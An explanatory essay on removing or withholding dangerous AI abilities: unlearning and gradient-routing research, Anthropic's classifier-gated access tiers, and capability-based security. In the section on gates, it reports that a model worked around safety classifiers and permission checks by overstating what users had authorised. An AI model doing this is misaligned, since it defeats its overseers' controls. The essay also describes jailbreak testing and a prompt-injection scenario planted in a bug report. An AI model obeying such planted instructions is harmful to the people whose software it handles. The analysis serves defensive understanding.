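The method in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) turns suppression into something closer to removal by training a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the outputs of the unlearned one. The new model copies the old one's behavior but has no direct access to whatever remains in the old weights. Rathi and Radford report that the result can match a model trained only on harmless data. But the new model needs as many training steps as the original did, so the method loses the main advantage of unlearning.

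### Unlearning during training

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) moved gradient ascent into pre-training. They removed the most medical fifth of the text from a set of educational web pages and trained models on the rest. Once every 50 training steps, they added a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table gives their results for models with about a billion parameters, as increases in loss over an unfiltered model. Loss here is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the correct answers to test questions.

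| Method | Rise in medical loss | Rise in biology loss | Medical tokens needed for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

Before fine-tuning, the RMU model performed worst on medicine, yet it needed only about 1.5 times as much text to recover as the plain filtered model. A model's test score is evidently a poor guide to how much text it needs to regain an ability. Gradient ascent during training raised the amount needed about twentyfold and did little extra harm to biology performance. Its advantage over filtering also grew with model size, from about threefold in the smallest models. Even so, two million tokens is a small amount of text.

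These budgets can be reconciled with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* because the experiments defined recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it predicted medical journal articles as well as the unfiltered model did. The unfiltered model had trained on web pages, so an attacker could probably close much of the gap just by teaching the filtered model how journal articles are written. *Deep Ignorance* tested recovery with factual questions. Recovery budgets are useful for ranking methods within one experiment, but they are a bad way to estimate how much training it would take to restore a dangerous ability.

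### Steering what is learned into a removable part

Every filter depends on labels, some of which are wrong. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues note in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of the targeted documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are actually targets. A more lenient setting would spare more harmless documents but let more of the targeted ones through.

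Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024), is an attempt to tolerate such mistakes. In ordinary training, software works backwards through the network after each prediction to calculate a gradient, which gives the change to each weight that would reduce the error. Gradient routing multiplies parts of this calculation by a mask that depends on the text. Learning continues as usual where the mask is 1, and no learning signal passes through where it is 0.

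Cloud and colleagues tried to remove an ability by adding extra neurons to a network, directing learning from the unwanted text towards them, and deleting them after training. They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, treating stories that mention forests or trees as the unwanted text. When every such story was labelled, filtering those stories out of the training data made the ability hardest to restore by retraining. When some labels were missing, their method did better than filtering, although the model got worse at the other stories.

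The likely reason is an effect called absorption. Once the extra neurons have become good at predicting forest stories, they also help predict the unlabelled ones. The rest of the network then has less error to correct, so it learns less about forests.

A larger test, on virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, had a more modest result. Deleting the chosen region at first hurt the model's performance on ordinary text slightly more than on virology text. After a brief repair and some retraining on two virology documents, the model's loss was 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

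### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues refined the method as Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. In each layer they reserve a small share of the weights for the unwanted subject. In their main test, which removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, this was one of 32 attention heads (units that move information between positions in the text) and 64 of 4,096 ordinary neurons. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

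| Text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | On | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as something else | Set to zero | All the others |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | On | All |

The middle row gets the model used to working without the reserved weights. After training, the developers set those weights to zero for good.

To measure how much ability remains after deletion when some text is unlabelled, the researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If they had instead filtered out the labelled Spanish before training, the model would still have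 learned from all 144 million unlabelled tokens. The leakage also shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

In experiments on Wikipedia text, the RMU model regained its knowledge of biology after training on 13 million tokens of biology text. A model trained on data without the biology articles needed 85 million. The SGTM model needed 92 million, as did a model trained with a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The SGTM model kept more knowledge of those neighbouring fields than the strictly filtered one. The full training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion), so an attacker needed about two-thirds of that amount to undo SGTM. SGTM also made training on general knowledge about 5–6% less efficient. Shilov and colleagues expect their models, like filtered ones, to use dangerous information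 supplied in the context.

### GRAM: several modules in one model

SGTM separates one subject from the rest, while gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which AE Studio developed with the AI company Anthropic, keep several subjects apart so that an operator can switch each on or off. The GRAM paper explicitly invokes least privilege to argue that different users should get models with different abilities according to trust and need. A separate filtered model for each group would achieve this, but each model would need its own training run.

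GRAM widens the feed-forward part of each layer, where much of a model's knowledge seems to reside. A large core is always on, and beside it sits one small module per restricted subject. The output is a sum:

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

E₁ is the core and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if the operator has switched its module on and 0 otherwise.

During training, text on a restricted subject passes through the core and the matching module. This text always trains the module, but it trains the core and the other shared weights only part of the time, with a probability the developers choose. In the largest set of dual-use tests, that probability was one half. A lower probability isolates the subject better but leaves the model less competent at it. General text always trains the shared weights. Some of the time, training on general text also switches on a randomly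 chosen module, so that the core learns to work with or without one.

AE Studio reports results as a compute ratio. For a model M and a subject D, it is

CR(M, D) = (step at which the baseline matched M's loss on D) / (step at which the baseline reached its own final loss on D)

The baseline is an ordinary model trained on all the data, and its ratio is 1 by definition. Suppose it trains for 100,000 steps, and a GRAM model with the virology module off predicts virology text as well as the baseline did at step 60,000. The GRAM model's compute ratio for virology is then 0.6. Ideally the ratio would be 1 for subjects to keep and 0 for subjects to remove, but in practice it can't fall to 0, because knowing English is enough to predict many of the words in a virology paper.

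### What the GRAM experiments found

The smallest experiment used 2 million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics and a model with 26 million parameters. Four topics had modules, and the other 44 trained the core. GRAM averaged 0.95 on topics whose modules were on and 0.94 on the core topics, while separately trained filtered models averaged 0.96 on both. On one removed topic, stories about a deadline, GRAM's score fell to 0.61 and filtering's to 0.65. With 20 modules, the separation weakened slightly but persisted.

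A more realistic experiment trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each had about 40 million tokens. GRAM performed nearly as well as filtering on everything the researchers measured, and it needed one training run instead of five to produce five versions of the model.

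The researchers then tried to bring the removed subjects back by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens. GRAM and filtering resisted about equally well. An unlearning method called MaxEnt, which trains the model to be as unsure as possible about unwanted text, lost most of its effect. AE Studio describes that number of tokens as the budget of a limited adversary and expects a larger budget to recover more, even from filtered models.

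The method closest to GRAM in performance was LoRA, which trains small sets of additional weights, called adapters, on top of a finished model. Here the finished model had been trained only on general text, and each adapter added knowledge of one restricted subject. LoRA matched GRAM in the main comparison, but their results differed in two further tests.

In one experiment, the researchers hid the labels on half of the training text. Filtering and LoRA had to treat all unlabelled text as general, so the core learned the restricted subjects, and the average compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.85 for both methods. GRAM processed unlabelled text with every module on and scored 0.60. AE Studio attributes the difference to absorption but hasn't tested that explanation directly.

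The other test turned on all four GRAM modules at once. The model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with all four on. Adding four LoRA adapters together made the model worse in every category. If modules generally combine this well, one training run with four modules provides 16 versions of a model. The test shows that permitted abilities can work side by side, but not whether someone could combine them to rebuild a forbidden one.

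AE Studio also trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM, LoRA and filtering performed similarly at every size. As the models grew, their performance on removed subjects fell further behind the baseline and fine-tuning recovered less of it, with little loss of general performance. But the attacker used half a million tokens regardless of model size, which made the attack relatively weaker on the larger models. The two largest sizes had only one training run each, and GRAM's score on the retained subject at 5 billion parameters was an outlier.

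In a plain-language account of the work, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues add that the trend is relative. Bigger models are still better in absolute terms at the subjects they are supposed to lack, so a much larger model with virology removed may still be better at virology than a small unrestricted one.

The evidence has other gaps. All the GRAM results come from predicting text, so nobody knows how well a model with a module turned off would do at an actual task, such as planning an experiment. No one has shown how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions without blurring the boundaries between modules. Anthropic has not used the method in its production models, and AE Studio expects that doing so would take considerable work.

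Where the modules are stored also matters. A developer who publishes the weights can delete the restricted modules first. But a company that serves both vetted and ordinary customers from one model has to keep them, so someone who steals the complete file gets every ability in it.

### What a clean cut could be

GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers about cybersecurity in general, so switching it off in the library agent might weaken the agent's ability to find flaws as well as its ability to build exploits. AE Studio acknowledges that when a wanted and an unwanted ability overlap heavily, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

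We can treat the knowledge behind each ability as a set, where W is what the wanted ability needs and U is what the unwanted one needs. To leave the wanted ability intact, we can remove only knowledge in U \ W, the part of U outside W. If that part is empty, we can't remove the unwanted ability without damaging the wanted one. If it contains something the unwanted ability can't work without, removing that piece is enough, and the shared knowledge can stay.

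Finding a flaw requires knowing, for example, why it is dangerous for a program to write past the end of a block of memory. Building an exploit requires the same knowledge, plus techniques for getting around the protections in modern operating systems. Those techniques are the natural candidates for U \ W, but a good maintainer may also want some of them to judge how urgent a flaw is. A strong model might also work out a missing technique from its remaining knowledge, a possibility that Barez and colleagues consider a basic limit on unlearning.

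A network may not store the abilities to be removed separately from those to be kept, even when the two sets are clearly distinct in principle. In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) observe that one component of a model may serve several abilities, and that one ability may be spread over many components. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing an ability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and claim only that gradient routing may achieve a better trade-off.

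Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested how much a network's internal arrangement affects unlearning. They trained six models of the same size on the same Wikipedia text, varying the share of training steps that used SGTM from none to all. Using SGTM for more steps made the activations for biology more distinct from those for other subjects. They kept the reserved weights in place and applied three ordinary unlearning methods to every model.

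For the same amount of forgetting, two of the methods did about four times less damage to unrelated subjects in the best-separated models than in the ordinary one. The third method did 1.3 times less damage, but that difference was within the margin of error. Because the text and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, this is fairly direct evidence that entanglement causes some of the damage, although SGTM may have changed other things about the models. It also suggests that developers can reduce entanglement inside the network by training differently.

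No training method can reduce the overlap in the subject matter itself. In the same experiment, performance fell more in the neighbouring fields of medicine, chemistry and environmental science than in distant subjects, and for one of the three unlearning methods it was unclear whether better separation protected these fields at all. In Glarou and Jaggi's billion-parameter models, every method that reduced medical knowledge also reduced knowledge of biology. Offensive and defensive security are probably closer to each other than medicine is to biology, and Casper and colleagues list the pair as a case where nobody yet knows whether filtering can work. To find out, researchers would have to score flaw-finding and exploit-building separately, in the same model, before and after the removal.

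## How laboratories withhold abilities from most users

Nobody has yet shown that developers can remove a model's ability to build exploits without damaging its ability to find flaws. AI companies keep releasing models with both abilities and have to decide who may use them. Anthropic has avoided training some models to build exploits, but it leaves that ability in the weights of its strongest models and controls who can use it.

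### Leaving an ability untrained

Anthropic experimented with reducing the cyber abilities of Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. It did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5, released in July, on cybersecurity tasks, according to that model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on its tests and safeguards. This is a much weaker measure than filtering, because the model still learns from public web pages, many of which discuss security, and still becomes very good at programming.

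The table compares Opus 5 with the earlier Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, a stronger model that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. Anthropic ran these tests with all safeguards off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model at least caused a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with a top score for exploitation | 0 | 4 | 13 |
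| ExploitBench: average flags captured, out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox 147: complete exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 |

OSS-Fuzz uses about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects. The model gets a fully patched program, with no hints about where a flaw might be, and has to find one and then take as much control of the program as it can. Crashing the program with a memory error scores 0.2, and taking over what the program does next scores 1. In ExploitBench, the model gets a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and the patch that fixes it. The 16 flags mark its progress from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code.

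On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 was almost level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but earned fewer than a third as many top scores for exploiting them (4 versus 13). On ExploitBench, it built three-quarters as many complete exploits. The gap is probably smaller on ExploitBench because the model gets a patch that shows the flaw, so it doesn't have to search for one, and it has up to 300 turns per attempt. In half the runs, the test software also prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped early. On OSS-Fuzz, the model has to exploit whatever flaw it finds, and some crashes can't be turned into anything worse. Top scores on OSS-Fuzz are also so rare that the ratio between the two models isn't very reliable.

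Anthropic says Opus 5 is substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. That fits the OSS-Fuzz and Firefox results better than the ExploitBench result. The ExploitBench result is probably more worrying for the maintainers of the open-source library, because an attacker can also start from a public bug report or a newly published patch.

On most of these measures, the jump from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is larger than the remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. CyberScoop reported that Opus 4.8 was only slightly better than Opus 4.7 at cybersecurity and generally much less able than Mythos Preview, the first model in the Mythos line. Opus 5 closed most of the gap without deliberate cyber training, and Anthropic thinks the improvement probably came from general progress. This is plausible, since someone who understands a large program well enough to repair it can often see how to break it.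 But without a cyber-trained version of Opus 5 for comparison, the figures can't show how much more capable that training would have made the model.

Outside testing found an even smaller gap. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks. It judged Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured networks once they had gained access. The simulations had no active defenders, so they don't show how the models would compare against a security team.

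When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it described a test in which models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for the task, yet Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models. The skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

Leaving an ability untrained therefore seems, at best, to delay its emergence. Because Opus 5 performed almost as well as Mythos 5 in some tests, Anthropic gave it nearly the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

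### One set of weights, two access tiers

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic launched both in June 2026 and, apart from a suspension later that month, has offered Fable to the general public and Mythos to approved organisations. Fable comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse and stop the main model from answering. At launch they covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying Fable's abilities into a competing model by collecting Fable's answers).

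Anthropic lifts some of these safeguards for Mythos users. The first were members of Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders and companies that run critical software. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the programme grew in June from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, in more than 15 countries. Anthropic also planned a tier for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. Splitting the tiers by field follows least privilege more closely than a single "trusted" level would, because a vaccine researcher doesn't need help with hacking.

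For cybersecurity, Anthropic has published the categories its classifiers are supposed to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spreading malware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Building exploits, breaking into systems to test their security | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
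| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, repairing known flaws, responding to an attack | Allow |

Anthropic has already changed which searches for software flaws it blocks. With Fable 5, it aimed to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. It lets Opus 5 and the later Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code at every access level, but the classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form that users install. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't.

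This would suit the library agent quite well, since it works on source code and doesn't need to build exploits. The distinction would be hard to make through training, because the two kinds of search require much of the same knowledge. A classifier can treat them differently because it checks each request as it arrives.

### What happens to a request

If a contributor asks the library agent, running on Fable 5.1, to turn a known flaw into a working attack, a probe reads the model's internal activations as it processes the request, much like the probes in the scoping experiments by Yunis and colleagues. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the probe screens all traffic and passes on anything it flags as related to cybersecurity. Running a small probe on everything presumably takes little compute, and it spares the company from running a second large model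 on every unrelated request.

The flagged traffic goes to a second language model, which Anthropic trained on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks generated by automated testers. This model takes the probe's result into account and decides whether to block the conversation. If it does, Fable doesn't answer. On most interfaces, the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead, and the contributor sees a notice along with whatever answer Opus 4.8 can and will give.

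If the contributor's organisation had approval for Mythos 5.1 with cyber safeguards lifted, the same weights could answer the request in full. With or without that approval, Anthropic requires the traffic to be available for safety monitoring, normally by keeping it for 30 days. The company can then look for attacks spread over many requests that might each seem harmless alone.

The fallback model, Opus 4.8, matters as much as the classifiers, because once a request reaches it, no wording can draw out a skill it lacks. In the 410 runs of ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 completed 2 exploits and Mythos 5.1 completed 222. The classifiers triggered consistently in all of Anthropic's cyber tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic didn't report separate results for it.

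This protection works only while the fallback model is much less capable. By August, Anthropic had switched the fallback for biology to Opus 5. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Opus 5 has less biological ability than Fable 5. Yet in the automated tests in Opus 5's system card, Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic cites other evidence that Mythos 5 is stronger, but judged by those tests alone, switching a flagged request to Opus 5 withholds very little ability.

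### The cost of false alarms

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Many of those sessions would have been harmless, because the company set the classifiers to block even requests that were probably benign, which it calls the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and that the margin was much larger than in any earlier launch.

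Even an accurate classifier will raise mostly false alarms if misuse is rare. Suppose one session in a thousand involves a real attempt at misuse, and the classifier flags 50 sessions in a thousand, including the real attempt. Then 49 of the 50 alarms are false. The actual rate of misuse may be quite different, but the share of false alarms rises as misuse gets rarer.

Fallbacks also affect some users much more than the average user. A security analyst may see one every hour, while a novelist may never see one. An article on longform.social reports that when Rob T. Lee, head of research at the security training organisation SANS Institute, ran his first tests, his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics was sent to Opus 4.8. Anthropic itself classes incident response as benign. In biology, the company at first blocked almost everything, including questions about lab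 results and symptoms. By August it had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

False alarms can also interrupt work that has nothing to do with security. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, the software vendor Waxell reports scores of 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. Since the weights are identical, the 5.1-point difference comes from the safeguards. The technology blogger paddo points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that the tasks involved no cybersecurity.

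Customers who dislike these interventions can switch to another provider. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI providers told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Axios also reported that some users of Fable 5.1 could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Waxell notes a drawback for businesses that had been relying on the extra screening, which now get less of it because of a setting they don't control.

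Anthropic tells users when Fable falls back, but Fable 5 launched with a hidden restriction on helping to develop advanced language models. After complaints, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make the restriction visible, apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false alarms. Visibility benefits security as well as business, because the case for denying by default depends on people noticing wrongful refusals. If a system silently gives a worse answer, users may conclude that the model isn't very good. According to paddo, some users thought so about Fable 5 in July, until an outside benchmarking company found that the weights hadn't changed and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

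### How well the gates hold

In Anthropic's launch tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks, but nobody in those tests was trying to get around the classifiers. An external bounty programme then produced no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour) in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt.

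The tests of Opus 5, which has nearly the same safeguards, were similar. In Anthropic's internal test, an attacking AI model could make 400 calls to the protected model, see when the safeguards blocked it, return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. It very rarely succeeded. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent roughly 100 hours testing the safeguards and completed one of the example tasks, using prompts designed for that task. These are good results for a content filter. Anthropic still thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

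In the best-known breach, a modest one, Amazon researchers found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that less able models, including Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often than before.

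A fallback can also introduce a risk. According to paddo, every successful attack in some of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. If this holds for agents in general, an attacker could benefit from triggering the classifier on purpose. For example, a stranger might fill a bug report with talk of exploits so that the library agent's next step runs on the older model, and plant instructions in the report that the older model is more likely to follow.

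### The 5.2 models

Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the only difference is the more permissive safeguards on Mythos.

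Users now get access to Mythos mainly through two programmes with open applications, the Cyber Verification Program for security teams and the Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. The cyber programme also covers less powerful models, such as Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, because they have their own restrictions. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. This 0.7-point gap is much smaller than the 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but the two benchmarks test different tasks, so the comparison doesn't establish that the classifiers have become more precise.

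The benchmark figures in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also show how fast ordinary models catch up with restricted ones:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, multi-stage cyber operations | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| CVE Rediscovery, finding known flaws | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

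With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 outscored Mythos 5.1 on all three. The scores don't show whether Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 any special training in these fields. Either way, a company that wanted to protect the public by offering only its second-best model would have to keep choosing an older one, or restrict the second-best model too, as Anthropic does.

The same figures suggest that OpenAI also separates its cyber abilities. Most of OpenAI's scores are for GPT-6 Astra, but its cybersecurity score is for GPT-6 Cyber. It is unclear from the name alone whether GPT-6 Cyber has different weights or just fewer safeguards.

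### Open weights and the baseline for blocking

Developers that publish their model weights, such as the Chinese company Moonshot AI with its Kimi K2 models, can't rely on classifiers to withhold an ability from most users, since anyone can run the model without them. These developers have to keep the ability out of the weights, as OpenAI tried to do with its gpt-oss models, or accept that every user gets it.

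Published models also affect which abilities companies withhold from most users. Anthropic judges a jailbreak partly by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. It gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A model that found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have helped attackers greatly. Finding it today would score zero, because every scanner detects it.

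This rule differs from Saltzer and Schroeder's least privilege, which limits access to what a job requires, regardless of whether others can get the same access elsewhere. Anthropic considers how much extra harm its model could make possible. That is reasonable for a company with millions of customers whose jobs it doesn't know, but it means the limits loosen as competitors' models improve, even if no customer's needs have changed.

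### Where a gate belongs

Sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 removes nothing from Fable and restricts none of its internal computation. The exploit-building ability stays in the weights, where Mythos customers use it every day, and anyone who stole the file would have it too. One could still argue that the fallback is weight-level scoping, because a flagged request runs on different weights. The system also resembles the design by Rauba and colleagues, with the probe as the monitor, the classifier as the allocator and the change of model as the enforcer. Opus 4.8 is less capable, which limits the answer, but only if the classifiers flag the request.

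An approved Mythos account isn't a capability token either, because it isn't tied to a particular resource. A token might let the library's maintainers attack only a test copy of their own software. Anthropic says the Cyber Verification Program lifts blocks on kinds of work, such as hunting for flaws or penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). Approval depends on who the customer is and doesn't specify which systems they may attack, so a penetration tester could use the same model against a client's server or a stranger's.

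Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful high-risk work differ in who is doing it and under what authorisation. A classifier that reads the conversation can judge only whether a claim of permission looks convincing, not whether it is true. The main model's account of what a user has authorised isn't dependable either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. During internal use, Mythos 5.1 also worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task.

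A gate is best classed as an external restriction on the channel between the user and the model. Like a reference monitor, it checks every request, but it does so by estimating what the text means and looking up the customer's status. This makes it easy to adjust. Anthropic could retrain a biology classifier in weeks without changing Fable, which no method of removing knowledge from weights would allow. Because the gate relies on an estimate, it can also misjudge a request in a way that a check for a valid token can't.

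The company grants a narrower capability through one product, Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests patches for a person to review. It runs on Mythos 5.2. When it ran on Mythos 5.1, it was available to every business on the Claude Enterprise plan, including those without direct access to Mythos. These customers get the results of one defensive use of the model, and the company doesn't have to let them ask it for exploits.

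## Object capabilities: authority carried by unforgeable references

In an object-capability system, a program can affect something only through a reference it holds, and that reference both identifies the thing and authorises its use. Access does not depend on the identity of whoever is asking, whereas Anthropic's access tiers depend on who the customer is.

The idea dates from the 1960s, when operating-system designers wanted to stop programs on a shared computer from interfering with each other.

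### The first capability lists

MIT researchers Dennis and Van Horn described capabilities in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966). In their design, each computation has a capability list. Each entry points to one object, such as a block of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it, such as "read" or "read and write".

The tokens are unforgeable because a program refers to an object by the object's position in the list, and it can change the list only by asking the supervisor, the core of the operating system. A program that guesses "entry 7" gets only what is in its own seventh entry, which it already had.

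A program can also start another one under its control. The new program's list is empty until the parent copies entries into it. The parent can copy only entries it holds, and it can reduce the rights they carry. *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Levy's 1984 history of these machines, gives debugging as one use. If a user tests a new procedure this way, an error in it can't destroy the user's other files. This design applied least privilege nine years before Saltzer and Schroeder gave the rule its standard wording.

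The first implementation ran at MIT on a PDP-1 minicomputer with five typewriter terminals, and students used it until the mid-1970s. In 1967, a group in Chicago began building a more ambitious machine that enforced the rules in hardware and kept tokens in separate registers and memory segments from ordinary data. The group never finished it, but several later designs adopted its method of protecting memory.

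### Hardy's confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX.
2. The staff wanted the compiler to record statistics in a file called STAT in the same directory, so they gave it a licence to write to any file in SYSX.
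3. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL.
4. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of BILL.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system checked whether the compiler had the right to write there, found that it did, and opened the file.
6. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records, which were lost.

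The check in step 5 correctly established that the compiler could write to BILL, but it should have tested whether the user could. The compiler had authority from both the user and Tymshare, and it had no way to tell the operating system which authority to apply. A program is called a confused deputy when it has legitimate authority and is led to use it for someone who lacks it.

Hardy considers having the compiler check the file name. It couldn't refuse every name in another directory, because users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. Its programmer couldn't have told it to refuse names in SYSX either, because that directory didn't exist when he wrote the code. The code became wrong later, when somebody granted the licence.

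Tymshare's repair was a new system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use for a request. The request to open BILL would have failed under the user's authority, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and files weren't the only things with access rules. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, he needed fourteen ANDs and ORs.

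With capability tokens, the compiler holds a token for STAT and uses it to write statistics. The user supplies a token for the file that should receive the debugging output, so a user without a token for BILL can't direct the output there. Programmers can do much the same on Unix today. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin course slides, describes a separate launcher that opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler, much as the command shell does for cat.

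### The same table by columns and by rows

In Hardy's story the compiler never needed access to BILL, so a narrower licence would have prevented the accident. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses a simpler version in which the compiler writes the billing records itself, so it needs that access and narrowing its permissions can't help. An access matrix for this version, with the statistics left out, has a row for each party and a column for each file. OUT is the file where an honest user would send debugging output.

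| | BILL | OUT |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | write | none |
| User | none | write |

An access control list is one column of this table, which the system stores with the file. The list for BILL allows the compiler to write to it. A capability list is one row, which the system stores with the program or user. The two arrangements hold the same information, but Miller and colleagues call the common belief that they are equivalent a myth. The table is a snapshot, so it doesn't specify how a program asks for access or how the entries may change.

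With access lists, a program has to name the file it wants, and a name carries no authority, so anyone can type "BILL" without having permission to write to that file. With tokens, the user's row has no token for BILL, so the user can't ask the compiler to write to it. The user can give the compiler the token for OUT, which adds OUT to the compiler's row for that run.

Even with the table stored by rows, the program has to select the token it is using. If the compiler instead asked for files by name and the system searched the compiler's row for a matching permission, the system would find one for BILL and the accident would happen again. Miller and colleagues define ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The program only has to name a resource, because its identity or surroundings already permit the action. They compare this to a door that opens by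 itself for anyone who is authorized. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on whose account the program is running under.

Access lists also tend to be coarse because someone has to write the names on them. An administrator can list a company's employees but not every short-lived program they start, so these systems usually grant rights to user accounts. Every program a person runs, even a game like Solitaire, then gets all of that account's rights. Capability systems instead give separate rights to each running program, and sometimes to each object inside a program.

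A deputy can still misuse its tokens. A badly written compiler, for example, could send debugging output through its own token for BILL. But tokens let the compiler's programmer keep the two purposes apart, which was impossible under ambient authority.

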